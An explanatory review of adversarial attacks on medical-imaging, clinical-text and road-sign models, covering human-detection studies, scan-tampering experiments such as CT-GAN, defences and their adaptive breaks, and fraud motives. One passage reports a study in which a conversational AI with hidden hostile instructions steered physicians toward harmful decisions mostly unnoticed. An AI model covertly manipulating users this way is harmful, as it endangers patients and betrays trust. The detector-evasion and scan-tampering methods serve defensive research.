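Most figures for rain and snow come from simulations. In *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019), simulated rain, haze and snow lowered detection performance by 48.2% to 74.5%, and a dirty lens could halve it. Poor exposure, which can wash out the symbol on a sign, was among the most damaging conditions. Those detectors are now old, but *Traffic Sign Detection Related to Weather Variations* (2026) found that the newer detector YOLOv8 also performed markedly worse on real video with artificial rain and snow added. Neither result measures how a complete car performs, since a car can use its map or retain a sign detected in one clear frame.

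### Why neither kind of test can replace the other

Random testing is a poor way to find rare failures. If one perturbation in a million changes a model's answer, a tester who tries 10,000 at random has about a 1% chance of finding one, whereas an attacker can use the model's gradient to find one directly.

Attack experiments show that a damaging input exists within a set limit on the size of the change, but not how often such inputs occur in normal use. They also usually search only among small changes. A model that withstands every change of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel could still fail on a blurred scan, because blur can change the pixels along a sharp edge by far more than 8 steps.

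Accidental errors can outnumber deliberate ones and still be easier to reduce. Suppose a hospital's model processes 100,000 scans a year, 2% of them have motion blur, and the model gets 60% of the blurred ones wrong, or 1,200 a year. Someone who alters 50 scans to support false insurance claims, and succeeds every time, causes only 50 errors. But all 50 support the false claims, while blur could cause errors in both directions. Staff could reduce the blur errors by repeating visibly blurred scans, but this would not help against a perturbation too faint to see.

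## Studies of whether people notice the changes

Papers on adversarial attacks often describe their perturbations as invisible to people, but few test this on anyone. Most researchers look at some of the altered images themselves, or calculate a similarity score and compare it with a cut-off. One common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and r is the root-mean-square change,

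PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(1 / r)

so a higher score means a smaller change. *Empirical analysis of adversarial robustness in 3D Gaussian Splatting*, about software that builds 3D scenes from photographs, treats changes as imperceptible above 30 dB. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* uses a cut-off of 40 dB. On a scale of 0 to 255, 30 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 8 brightness steps, and 40 dB to about 2.5. The altered images in the 3D study averaged 36.7 dB, so they count as invisible by one cut-off and visible by the other. The score also averages over the whole image, so a strong change in one corner can score the same as faint noise everywhere.

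In the best-known medical study, Finlayson and colleagues also called their perturbations human-imperceptible because of the method they used, without testing them on people. Allyn, Allou and colleagues point this out in *Adversarial attack on deep learning-based dermatoscopic image recognition systems* (2020).

### Faint noise in skin photographs and heart traces

Allyn and colleagues tested whether people could see noise added to photographs of skin lesions. They trained one network to sort the photographs into seven types of lesion, and another to add faint noise that would make the first label every lesion an ordinary mole. The noise had this effect on all 2,003 test images. Two observers then viewed 50 images and flagged 58.3% of the altered ones and 57.5% of the unaltered ones, so they did about as well as if they had guessed at random. This is good evidence that the noise was hard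 to see, but the test was small, the images were only 256 pixels square, and the paper doesn't report whether either observer was a dermatologist.

The visibility thresholds that Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues reported for pathology images rest on even less, one doctor looking at three image tiles.

Standard attacks can be easy to see in other kinds of medical data. In *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2019) attacked a network that diagnoses irregular heartbeats from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. PGD left small square steps that a heart doesn't produce. Two clinicians looked at 100 pairs of traces, each with an original and a PGD version, and picked out the altered one 95% of the time on average.

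Han and colleagues then changed the attack to average each point of the perturbation with its neighbours, and searched for a perturbation that still worked after this smoothing. The clinicians' success rate fell to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The smoothed attack changed the network's diagnosis on 74% of the traces it had originally classified correctly. So an attacker can make the changes much harder to see, but has to design the attack for the kind of data being changed.

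The clinicians also judged whether the two traces in each pair showed the same type of heartbeat, and on average they said yes for 98.6% of 250 pairs. In *ECGadv* (2019), cardiologists likewise gave altered traces the same diagnosis as the originals. A clinician may therefore notice that a trace looks odd and still read it correctly.

### Mammograms with cancer added or removed

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, changed the medical content of the image instead of adding faint noise. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator network makes images and a discriminator network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" in this name means that the two networks are trained against each other.

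They trained one generator to make mammograms with cancer look healthy, and another to make healthy ones look cancerous. If y is the original image, G(y) is the altered one and D is the discriminator's score for how closely an image resembles real mammograms of the desired kind, each generator learned to minimise

−D(G(y)) + ‖G(y) − y‖² / ‖y‖²

The first term rewards a convincing change of diagnosis, and the second penalises differences from the original, which keeps the rest of the breast largely unchanged. The team initialised the discriminator with the parameters of the diagnostic model it planned to attack, so the test assumed an attacker with some knowledge of the target.

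The diagnostic model correctly classified 363 of the 438 original test images. It changed its classification for the altered versions of 251 of those 363 images (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer changed the classification for 42 of 44 images, and adding them changed it for 209 of 319.

These results aren't quite equivalent to a successful attack with faint noise, which leaves the evidence for the correct answer in the image. If a generator adds something that looks like a tumour, a model that reports cancer may be classifying the altered image correctly. Zhou and colleagues asked the radiologists only whether each image was real, not what they would diagnose, so it's unclear how many of the altered images count as adversarial examples.

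Five breast-imaging specialists took part. After practising on real mammograms, they marked each of 436 images, half of them altered, "real", "not real" or "unsure". They then trained on 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, with no further explanation. Finally, they judged 440 new images.

| Reader (years in breast imaging) | Altered images identified, before training | After | Real images recognised, before training | After |
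|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (14) | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 2 (13) | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 3 (12) | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 4 (7) | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Before training, the readers identified between 29% and 71% of the altered images, and the most experienced reader identified the fewest.

The table gives little support for Zhou and colleagues' statement that the training showed promise. On average, the five readers identified 49% of altered images after training, up from 46%, but recognised only 78% of real images, down from 83%. Reader 3 clearly improved. Reader 2 identified more altered images but recognised fewer than half of the real ones, which looks more like greater suspicion than greater skill. Reader 5 got worse at finding altered images. A longer course with a teacher might work better.

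False alarms would be a bigger problem in a clinic, where altered images would be far rarer than in this test. Reader 4, the best of the five, called 6% of real mammograms fake before training. If one mammogram in 1,000 were altered, that reader would question about 60 real ones for each altered one they saw, and would miss 29% of the altered ones. However, the readers had less detail to work with than usual, because the team had reduced the images from as much as 4,096 by 3,328 pixels to 1,728 by 1,408.

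### Tumours in CT scans

The readers in Zhou and colleagues' study knew they were judging whether images were real. A radiologist at work is looking for disease and has no particular reason to suspect the scan. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky and colleagues, 2019) tested both situations with three radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience.

The attack software cuts a small cube out of a CT scan of the lungs, blanks out its centre and uses a GAN to fill the gap so that it fits the surrounding tissue. A GAN trained on large nodules adds a tumour, while another trained on tiny harmless nodules removes one. The software then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back.

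In the blind trial, the three radiologists each diagnosed 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. They found cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the 30 scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans whose tumours the software had removed. They made one mistake in 60 readings of untouched scans. They agreed that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. Only one radiologist mentioned anything odd, some noise where a tumour had been removed.

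The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 70% for added tumours, but only from 96% to 90% for removed ones. The warning probably helped more with added tumours because they gave a suspicious radiologist something to examine, whereas removed tumours left only ordinary-looking tissue.

As a control, the team pasted real tumours into ten healthy scans without a GAN. One of the radiologists identified all ten as fake, from signs such as cut-off airways and mismatched noise, but also called three of ten real scans fake. This suggests that radiologists can spot crude tampering when they are looking for it.

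Mirsky and colleagues also showed how an attacker might gain access to the scans. With a hospital's permission, they waited until cleaners opened the doors at night, then spent 30 seconds connecting a small computer between a CT scanner's workstation and the hospital network. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images, which the hospital's system sent unencrypted.

In 2019, this kind of tampering required training a special network. *MedForge* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that image editors that follow written instructions can now add or remove lesions in real scans. Its collection of such edits covers 19 kinds of disease.

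### X-rays made entirely by AI

Recent studies of entirely synthetic X-rays suggest that radiologists are better at spotting them when told to expect them, but still make mistakes. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (Radiological Society of North America, 2026) describes a study of 17 radiologists. The researchers first asked them to rate the technical quality of X-rays made with ChatGPT, then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41% of the radiologists had spotted the AI-generated images. Once they knew that the set contained synthetic images, they told real from synthetic with an average accuracy of 75%. The medical journal JUCM reported that they diagnosed the conditions shown with about 92% accuracy on both real and synthetic X-rays.

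Synthetic images are harder to detect when they are based on a real one, which is closer to what someone tampering with a patient's scan would do. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used two general-purpose image generators to make diseased chest X-rays, either from a written description alone or from a description and a real healthy X-ray. Four radiologists identified 56% of the images made from text alone as synthetic, but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. They wrongly called 7.6% of real X-rays synthetic.

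Several readers together may do much better than one. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists individually identified 74% of synthetic X-rays and 86% of real ones, but voting as a group raised their accuracy to 96.7%. The individual scores aren't comparable with Wang and colleagues' because the two studies used images from different generators. A hospital could also hardly have a group of radiologists vote on every scan.

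### What radiologists and models look at

In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) removed fine detail from mammograms to test whether models and radiologists rely on the same features. If they did, an attacker would find it hard to mislead one without misleading the other.

Ten radiologists read the same 720 exams. The researchers blurred the images in each exam with one of nine filter settings, from no blur to severe blur, chosen at random for each radiologist. The models made predictions for every exam at every setting. Since no radiologist read the same exam twice, the team used a statistical model to fill in the missing combinations. It gives the probability that a reader calls a breast malignant as

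σ(b + μ + γ + ν)

where σ is the function that turns a score into a probability. The score adds up a baseline for the type of lesion (b), the particular case (μ), the effect of the blur on that type of lesion (γ) and the reader's own habits (ν). A negative γ means that the blur makes readers less likely to report cancer.

Blur impaired both the radiologists and the models in detecting microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. For soft-tissue lesions, such as masses, it impaired the models but had almost no effect on the radiologists. According to earlier research, most of the blur settings were strong enough for radiologists to see, so they could apparently tell that detail was missing and still read soft-tissue lesions about as well.

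The extra detail the models used was also mostly outside the areas that radiologists found suspicious. Seven radiologists marked the most suspicious areas in 120 of the exams. For soft-tissue lesions, blurring everything outside those areas harmed the models' predictions about as much as blurring the whole image. Yet models trained on blurred images separated malignant soft-tissue lesions from other cases about as well as models trained on sharp ones. The models trained on sharp images had therefore learned to depend on fine detail that was not essential to the diagnosis.

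The finding by Makino and colleagues fits the account by Ilyas and colleagues, in which models learn useful patterns that people ignore. It may also explain why faint noise can change a model's answer without changing a radiologist's. But the link to adversarial perturbations is an inference, because Makino and colleagues removed information rather than running an attack, and they had only about 30 malignant soft-tissue cases.

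### When the model and the image disagree

Zhou and colleagues argue that a clinician may easily catch an attack that uses faint noise, even without seeing the noise, because the model's wrong answer won't match what the image plainly shows. The ECG studies partly support this argument, since clinicians read the altered traces correctly. But the argument holds only if the clinician examines the image independently and trusts that reading over the software's.

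Radiologists seem to correct some of the ordinary errors that software makes. The review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study at several hospitals in which two fracture-detection programs were 92.2% and 92.7% accurate on their own, while radiologists using AI reached 97.6%. These figures don't show how often the radiologists overruled a wrong answer, and nobody had designed the errors to cause harm.

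This check fails when an attacker convincingly adds or removes a tumour, because the model and the clinician are then likely to agree. Mirsky and colleagues tested a lung-cancer model that classified all 30 scans with added tumours as cancerous and missed the cancer in 26 of the 30 scans with tumours removed. The radiologists' results were similar. A clinician would need other evidence, such as an earlier scan or a biopsy. A follow-up scan might not help, since Mirsky and colleagues found an attacker could simulate a tumour's growth.

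*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether doctors resist bad advice. In it, 225 physicians from 42 countries made decisions about cases in their own field, neurological intensive care. Each used the same AI model under two sets of hidden instructions, one to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones.

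With the hostile instructions, harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%, and correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. More experienced physicians were not clearly less susceptible. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile assistant, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the experiment suspected systematic manipulation.

This is strong evidence against relying on a doctor's expertise as the only safeguard, but it probably overstates the danger from an altered image. The hostile assistant tried to persuade the physicians and could adapt its arguments during the conversation. A fooled image classifier just gives a wrong label, which a doctor can check against the picture. A vision-language model falls in between, because it can generate a plausible explanation for its mistake without being instructed to mislead. None of these experiments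 gave clinicians a faintly perturbed scan with the model's wrong answer and recorded their decisions, so it is still unknown how often they would catch the error.

### Drivers and clinical coders

There is much less evidence on road signs and medical records. Eykholt and colleagues didn't test whether drivers would take their stickers for graffiti, and Raja and Tuwani didn't test whether clinical coders would overlook their typos, though both claims are plausible. Mondal's human raters judged altered medical text, but not hospital records.

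In both cases, whether a person corrects the model's error may matter more than whether they notice the change. A driver can still read a stop sign with stickers on it, so safety depends on whether the driver realises that the car isn't slowing down and brakes in time. A coder who reads "tacheostomy" will almost certainly know what it means, but can restore the missing code only if the hospital still has someone read the summary after the model has coded it.

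## Tests of defences

A defence that stops every known attack may fail once an attacker learns how it works. The accepted rule is therefore to test it against an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence and limited only by the perturbation budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) showed the need for this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by breaking defences from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted.

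### Defences that only hide the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences whose designers claimed robustness against white-box attacks. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. An attack such as PGD then fails and the model looks robust, although the damaging perturbations still exist. The team broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

One of these defences compressed or cropped each image before classifying it. JPEG compression rounds numbers off, so a tiny change to the input usually doesn't change the output, and the gradient is zero or undefined. The attack ran each image through the compression but computed the gradient as if the image were unchanged, which works because a compressed image is very similar to the original. Accuracy fell to 0% even for the strongest version of the defence. Hospital software that compresses or crops scans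 would therefore give little protection against an attacker who knows what it does.

Another defence resized each image at random and added a random border. Its designers' strongest attack left the model with 32.8% accuracy. They called it "computationally impossible" for an attack to average over many more of the random choices. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, using expectation over transformation, and reduced accuracy to 0%.

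The paper lists signs that a defence is only hiding the gradient. One sign is that a one-step attack does better than one with many steps. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the size of the change. The two defences that didn't hide the gradient were both forms of adversarial training, and the team could not disprove their designers' claims.

By 2020, nearly all designers were testing their defences with their own adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, studied thirteen recent defences and broke or weakened all of them. They reduced the accuracy of one defence, combined with adversarial training, from a claimed 50% under attack to 0.16%. Designers had often reused an attack built for another defence.

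Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because each must fit the defence it targets. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. One agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of real published ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones would probably do better.

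### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The inner step, the maximum, is an attack. The training program keeps the parameters θ fixed and uses PGD to search for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer step is ordinary training on the altered images. *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives the update as

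θ ← θ − η · average of ∇θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* is the perturbation that the attack found, η sets how far the parameters move, and the average covers a small batch of images. The program then attacks the next batch using the new parameters.

Adversarial training with seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes eight gradient calculations per update instead of one. Training with a one-step attack would take less computation, but models trained this way have failed against PGD.

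Mądry and colleagues expected a model that withstands PGD to withstand other gradient-based attacks. But the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites later work in which the protection was mostly limited to the types of attack used in training. Both can be true if other attacks under the same limit on perturbation size do little better than PGD, but different kinds of perturbation still fool the model. For example, a sign classifier trained to resist faint noise could still fail on stickers, which change a small area a lot.

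Adversarial training often makes a model less accurate on unaltered images. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, whereas ordinary networks reach about 95%.

In diagnosis, this is an ethical question as well as a technical one, because the extra errors affect patients whose scans nobody has altered. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) provide figures that can be used to estimate the trade-off. They tested cancer-detection models on sets of images that were half clean and half altered, with changes of at most 0.004, or one brightness step. The table compares adversarial training with a detector, a separate network that removes suspicious images before they reach the model.

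| Defence | Chest CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Detector | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

On mammograms, the detector made no mistakes, so the model received only clean images. The hardened model's accuracy on clean mammograms was therefore 70.4%, compared with 76.4% for the ordinary one. From the mixed results, one can work out that the hardened model got about 63% of the altered mammograms right and the ordinary model 24%. Adversarial training thus loses 6 points on clean images and gains 39 on altered ones. If p is the share of mammograms that someone has altered, it reduces the total number of errors only when

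39p > 6(1 − p)

which means that p must be above about 13%. If attacks are rarer than that, adversarial training causes more wrong diagnoses than it prevents.

This treats every error as equally bad. A hospital might accept some extra random errors to prevent deliberate ones, since an attacker can choose the victim and the wrong diagnosis. But the patients harmed by the extra errors would mostly not be the ones protected from attack. The loss of accuracy also isn't inevitable. On CT, where the detector was nearly perfect, the hardened model did slightly better on images that were almost all clean.

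Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, report greater robustness with no loss on the main task. Their model is meant to help hospitals choose scanner settings that keep the radiation dose low. It uses CT images of a phantom, a plastic block that stands in for a patient. For each image, it estimates how confident a human observer would be that the image contains a small cylinder, and marks where the cylinder is.

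Balli and colleagues attacked the model with a method that searches for the smallest change that alters its rating. The attack's success rate per image fell from 52% to 7% after adversarial training. Performance on clean images, measured by a score that combines detection and location, did not change significantly. Retraining on adversarial examples computed in advance brought no improvement; the attack had to be recomputed as the model changed.

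The task is much narrower than diagnosis. All the images came from one scanner and one phantom, with cylinders of five diameters and two levels of contrast. Tumours vary far more in shape and texture, so training that reduces a model's reliance on fragile features may lower performance more in diagnosis.

The attack may also have been weak. It has no fixed limit on the size of the change, so it should succeed on nearly every image when the model has no defence. A success rate of 52% suggests that the search often got stuck. The team did not test PGD, but they did use the one-step method, which almost never succeeded against the hardened model at budgets up to 0.01 and succeeded about 60% of the time at 0.1.

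### Detecting altered images

A detector leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and is meant to flag altered images. One common design adds a small disturbance, such as random noise, to the image and compares the model's outputs before and after. The noise should have little effect on the output for a genuine image, but an adversarial perturbation depends on a precise pattern, so noise may disrupt it and restore the original diagnosis.

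Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging*, tested this on chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs. Their models give a number between 0 for healthy and 1 for diseased. The detector adds noise eight times and takes the median change in this number. It flags the image if the change towards the other diagnosis is larger than

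θ = 2 × std(t)

where t is the change that noise causes on clean images, and std is its standard deviation. (Here θ is a threshold, not the model's parameters.) The noise was typically about 8 brightness steps, while most of the attacks had budgets of no more than 2.5.

The detector flagged an average of 94.8% of altered images and 3.0% of clean ones across three network designs, three kinds of image and four attacks. These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the diagnosis. When the researchers included failed attacks for one chest X-ray model, detection was 86.1%, though missing a failed attack does little harm.

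False alarms are a bigger practical problem. If a hospital processed 100,000 scans a year and someone altered 50 of them, this detector would flag about 47 of the altered scans and 3,000 clean ones, so only about one alarm in 65 would be genuine.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska list "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They argue that an attack that survives noise is hard to create, but did not try to create one. They accept that the detector would be less effective against patches, but expect people to notice patches in a medical image.

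The tests' set-up made the iterative attacks easy to disrupt, because they stopped as soon as the diagnosis changed. This leaves the image close to the point where the model switches between answers, so a little noise can push it back. In the linear model from the first section, the full attack moved the score from 1.52 to −1.49, while noise of the strength used here would typically move it by only about 0.01. Such noise would almost never undo that attack, but it could easily undo one that stopped at −0.005. Deep networks are not linear, but the same reasoning suggests that an attacker should continue past the switching point.

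Tramèr and colleagues had already broken two detectors based on the same principle. The designers of one claimed that it detected 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 photographs. To evade it, the team chose an ordinary photograph xₜ from another class and searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖²

where z is the model's list of scores for all classes. The altered image then got the wrong label with the same confidence as an ordinary photograph. This lowered detection to between 10% and 17%, depending on the detector's settings. When the team also averaged over random noise during the search, detection fell to 0% and the model was wrong every time.

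An attacker could do the same to the radiology detector by choosing a healthy scan and searching for a perturbation that makes a diseased scan produce the same output as the healthy one, both with and without noise. No one appears to have published a test of this, so for now the 94.8% figure applies only to attackers who don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it.

Joel and colleagues trained five detectors on clean and altered cancer images. Against PGD with a budget of 0.004, the best detector correctly classified 100% of CT images and mammograms and 90% of MRI scans as clean or altered. The weakest was right on 67% of mammograms; guessing would give 50%. Smaller perturbations were harder to detect but did less damage.

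These attacks weren't adaptive either, but *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes one that was. Many detectors look for unusual values in the diagnostic model's internal features, where standard attacks on medical images stand out. The adaptive attack adds a term to its loss that keeps these features close to those of clean images. In a follow-up, *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (2023), the method evaded leading detectors while keeping the perturbations small. This is direct evidence from medical images that a detector's success against standard attacks doesn't carry over to adaptive ones.

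### Defences for clinical text

Spelling correction is the obvious defence against typos. A corrector with a medical dictionary should change "tacheostomy" back to "tracheostomy", the closest word. It might not correct "cbg", Raja and Tuwani's altered form of "cabg" (heart bypass), because "CBG" is a common abbreviation for capillary blood glucose.

In experiments on film reviews, Pruthi and colleagues put a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. This model represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and the unordered letters in between, so "hypertnesion" and "hypertension" are the same input. It then predicts the intended word from the context. When an attacker chose one change per review, this defence raised BERT's accuracy from 45.8% to 75%. It probably helps by reducing the number of different inputs an attacker can create, since character-aware models that process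 every letter in order did badly in the same study.

In clinical notes, a spelling checker can't treat every misspelling as an attack, because genuine notes contain many. The MATCH study by Wang and colleagues used the number of misspelled words as a warning sign. This worked well when the attack added many typos, but not when it replaced words with other correctly spelled words. The smallest attack in that study could change 4% of the words, about twice the share changed by Raja and Tuwani's 30 typos in a 1,400-word summary, so counting misspellings might well miss their attack.

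MATCH itself compares the note with the patient's other data. One network processes the discharge summary, and another processes 90 vital signs and laboratory measurements from the last 120 hours of the stay. Two small networks, p₁ and p₂, convert the features F₁ and F₂ from these into a common form. Training on clean records brings the two results close together. MATCH then flags a record with note m₁ and measurements m₂ if

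‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖₂ > δ

where δ is a threshold that depends on how many false alarms the hospital will accept. An attacker who changes only the note should make the two disagree.

The table shows the model's accuracy in predicting readmission under the word-replacement attack. Without an attack, its accuracy was 67.2%. The researchers reversed the prediction for every note that MATCH flagged.

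| Words the attacker may change | No defence | Adversarial training | MATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 52.2% |
| 8% | 45.0% | 46.4% | 52.3% |
| 16% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 52.5% |

MATCH did better than adversarial training, but random guessing would be right 50% of the time. At the largest perturbation budget, MATCH could detect just over 60% of the altered notes if the hospital accepted false alarms on 20% of genuine ones. Combining it with the spelling count gave nearly perfect detection of typos. MATCH alone was much weaker against them, so most of that performance probably came from the spelling count.

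The method assumes that the attacker can't change the measurements, and the researchers didn't test an attack designed to keep the note consistent with them. The method also works only if the other data contain the same information as the note. Blood pressure readings may support a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but a check on billing codes for operations would need something like the operating theatre's log.

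Feature filtering removes the words that an attacker is most likely to use. In *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, Fatehi and colleagues deleted the names of all 25 cancer types from the pathology reports and trained a new model on what remained. Accuracy on unaltered reports fell from 96.2% to 95.4%. Adding three copies of "breast" had cut the original model's accuracy to 23.4% but had no effect on the new model.

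The test used the same attack words that the filter removes, so this result was almost guaranteed. An attacker who knew about the filter would look for other words the new model relies on, such as the names of typical procedures or cell types. Filtering also suits this task unusually well, because a long pathology report contains plenty of other evidence about the type of cancer. But in ICD coding, "tracheostomy" may be the main evidence for a code, and deleting it would itself cause the kind of error an attacker wants.

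### Measures outside the model

Hospitals and car makers can also check the input, or limit the harm a wrong answer can do. A hospital could have each scanner compute a cryptographic hash of every new image, a short string that changes if even one pixel does. The diagnostic software would recompute the hash and reject the image if the two didn't match. The scanner would also need to sign the hash with a secret key, since otherwise an attacker could alter the image and replace the hash too.

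Hashing should stop any perturbation that someone adds after capture, however faint. It would also stop tumours added between the scanner and the archive, as in the CT-GAN attack, if the scanner signs the image before it is intercepted. It doesn't stop a patch on the camera lens or a pattern etched into a microscope slide, because these alter the image before it is hashed. It also can't protect against someone who controls the scanner or its key. The software has to check the hash before it crops or compresses the image, because those steps also change the file. Hashing a finished discharge summary would prevent later tampering, but not typos that its author put there.

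A car can compare the signs it detects with its map, which should catch a 35 mph sign that the camera reads as 85, or a false stop sign in the middle of a motorway. But maps go out of date and may not include temporary limits at roadworks. Always following the map would make the car ignore genuine new signs, while always following the camera would make the check useless. Adopting the lower of the two limits would prevent the 85 mph error, but the car would still obey a false limit of 5 km/h. A map that records stop signs could also help against attacks that hide a sign for the car's whole approach, which spatial memorization can't stop.

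Combining several sensors helps when an attack affects only one of them. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it can show that a projected "sign" is only light on a wall. It helps much less against stickers on a real sign, because they do not change the sign's shape or position. Only cameras can read the printing, and a second camera may not help if its model has similar weaknesses. Radar and lidar can still make a missed stop sign less dangerous by detecting crossing traffic.

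Software can also send doubtful cases to a person. This works for many ordinary errors, but it depends on how the software identifies doubtful cases. Low confidence is a poor signal of an attack, as Finlayson and colleagues' results showed. Disagreement with an earlier scan or another model would be a better reason for review, although a transferred attack may fool both models. The reviewer also needs time to examine the image independently, and clinicians don't reliably recognise convincing fakes or bad advice.

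### Certified robustness

Certified robustness replaces testing with a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation within a stated distance will change the model's answer. The most widely used method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise, and gives the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has a probability p above one half, the answer can't change for any perturbation smaller than

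R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is the upper limit on the perturbation's Euclidean size (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

Suppose σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99% of the noisy copies get the same label. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, so R is about 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so changing each by a gives a perturbation of size 388a. The guarantee therefore covers a uniform change of only 0.58 / 388 ≈ 0.0015, or about four tenths of a brightness step. Ma and colleagues' attacks reduced the accuracy of medical models to almost 0% with changes of only one brightness step, and a change of that size at every pixel would fall outside this guarantee.

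More noise would extend the guarantee, but noise of 0.25 is already 64 brightness steps, enough to hide much of the fine detail in a scan. Taking more samples helps only a little. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies got the same label, the software could guarantee that label only against a uniform change of about 0.6 of a step, at a 99.9% confidence level. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that certified distances are typically smaller than perturbations people can't see, and that certification takes substantial computation.

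A certificate also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which was designed to defeat certified defences. It makes changes that are larger than the certified distance but look natural, such as smooth shifts in colour, and the altered image can receive a wrong label with its own certificate. The original image's certificate remains valid because it covers only changes within the certified distance.

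The gap is even wider for road signs. Suppose stickers change a tenth of the 3,072 values in a small picture of a sign, each by half the brightness range. The perturbation then has size 0.5 × √307 ≈ 8.8, about 15 times the distance guaranteed in the example above. Guarantees of this kind don't cover such stickers, even though a driver can still read the sign.

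## Motives, recorded incidents and the dispute over the threat

Defences against adversarial perturbations reduce accuracy or require extra computing power or staff time, so their value to a hospital or car maker depends partly on how likely an attack is. Researchers have argued about this since 2018, mostly by reasoning about motives and costs, because they have had no confirmed incidents to study.

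### Who would gain from a wrong answer

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known warning about medicine in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They argue that US health care already gives many people a reason to manipulate diagnostic models. Insurers process billions of claims a year, and their decisions direct trillions of dollars. Payment depends on the codes that record each patient's diagnoses and treatment. Doctors and hospitals want to be paid as much as possible, while insurers want to pay as little as they can.

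Many providers already shape their records to bring in higher payments. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues say that upcoding is rampant and that medical fraud as a whole is a $250 billion industry. Other practices are harder to judge. The Endocrine Society, a professional body for hormone specialists, recommended that doctors not bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination. It suggested billing instead for the syndrome's component conditions, such as high blood pressure. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor has chosen the codes to influence the insurer's decision.

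Insurers increasingly use machine learning to catch fraud. Billing teams could respond with software that searches for the best-paying codes that won't set off the detector. Whoever writes the record or takes the photograph already controls what the model receives, so they wouldn't have to break into the insurer's computers.

The *Science* article and an earlier technical paper by Finlayson and colleagues describe other attackers, all hypothetical. A drug company could perturb the scans taken after treatment so that a model measures smaller tumours. An insurer that has to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy could perturb the mildly positive photographs. A doctor might try to help a patient by choosing words that get a painkiller prescription past a model that predicts opioid abuse. In the article's illustration, changing "back pain" to "lumbago" and "alcohol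 abuse" to "alcohol dependence" lowers the patient's predicted risk from high to low.

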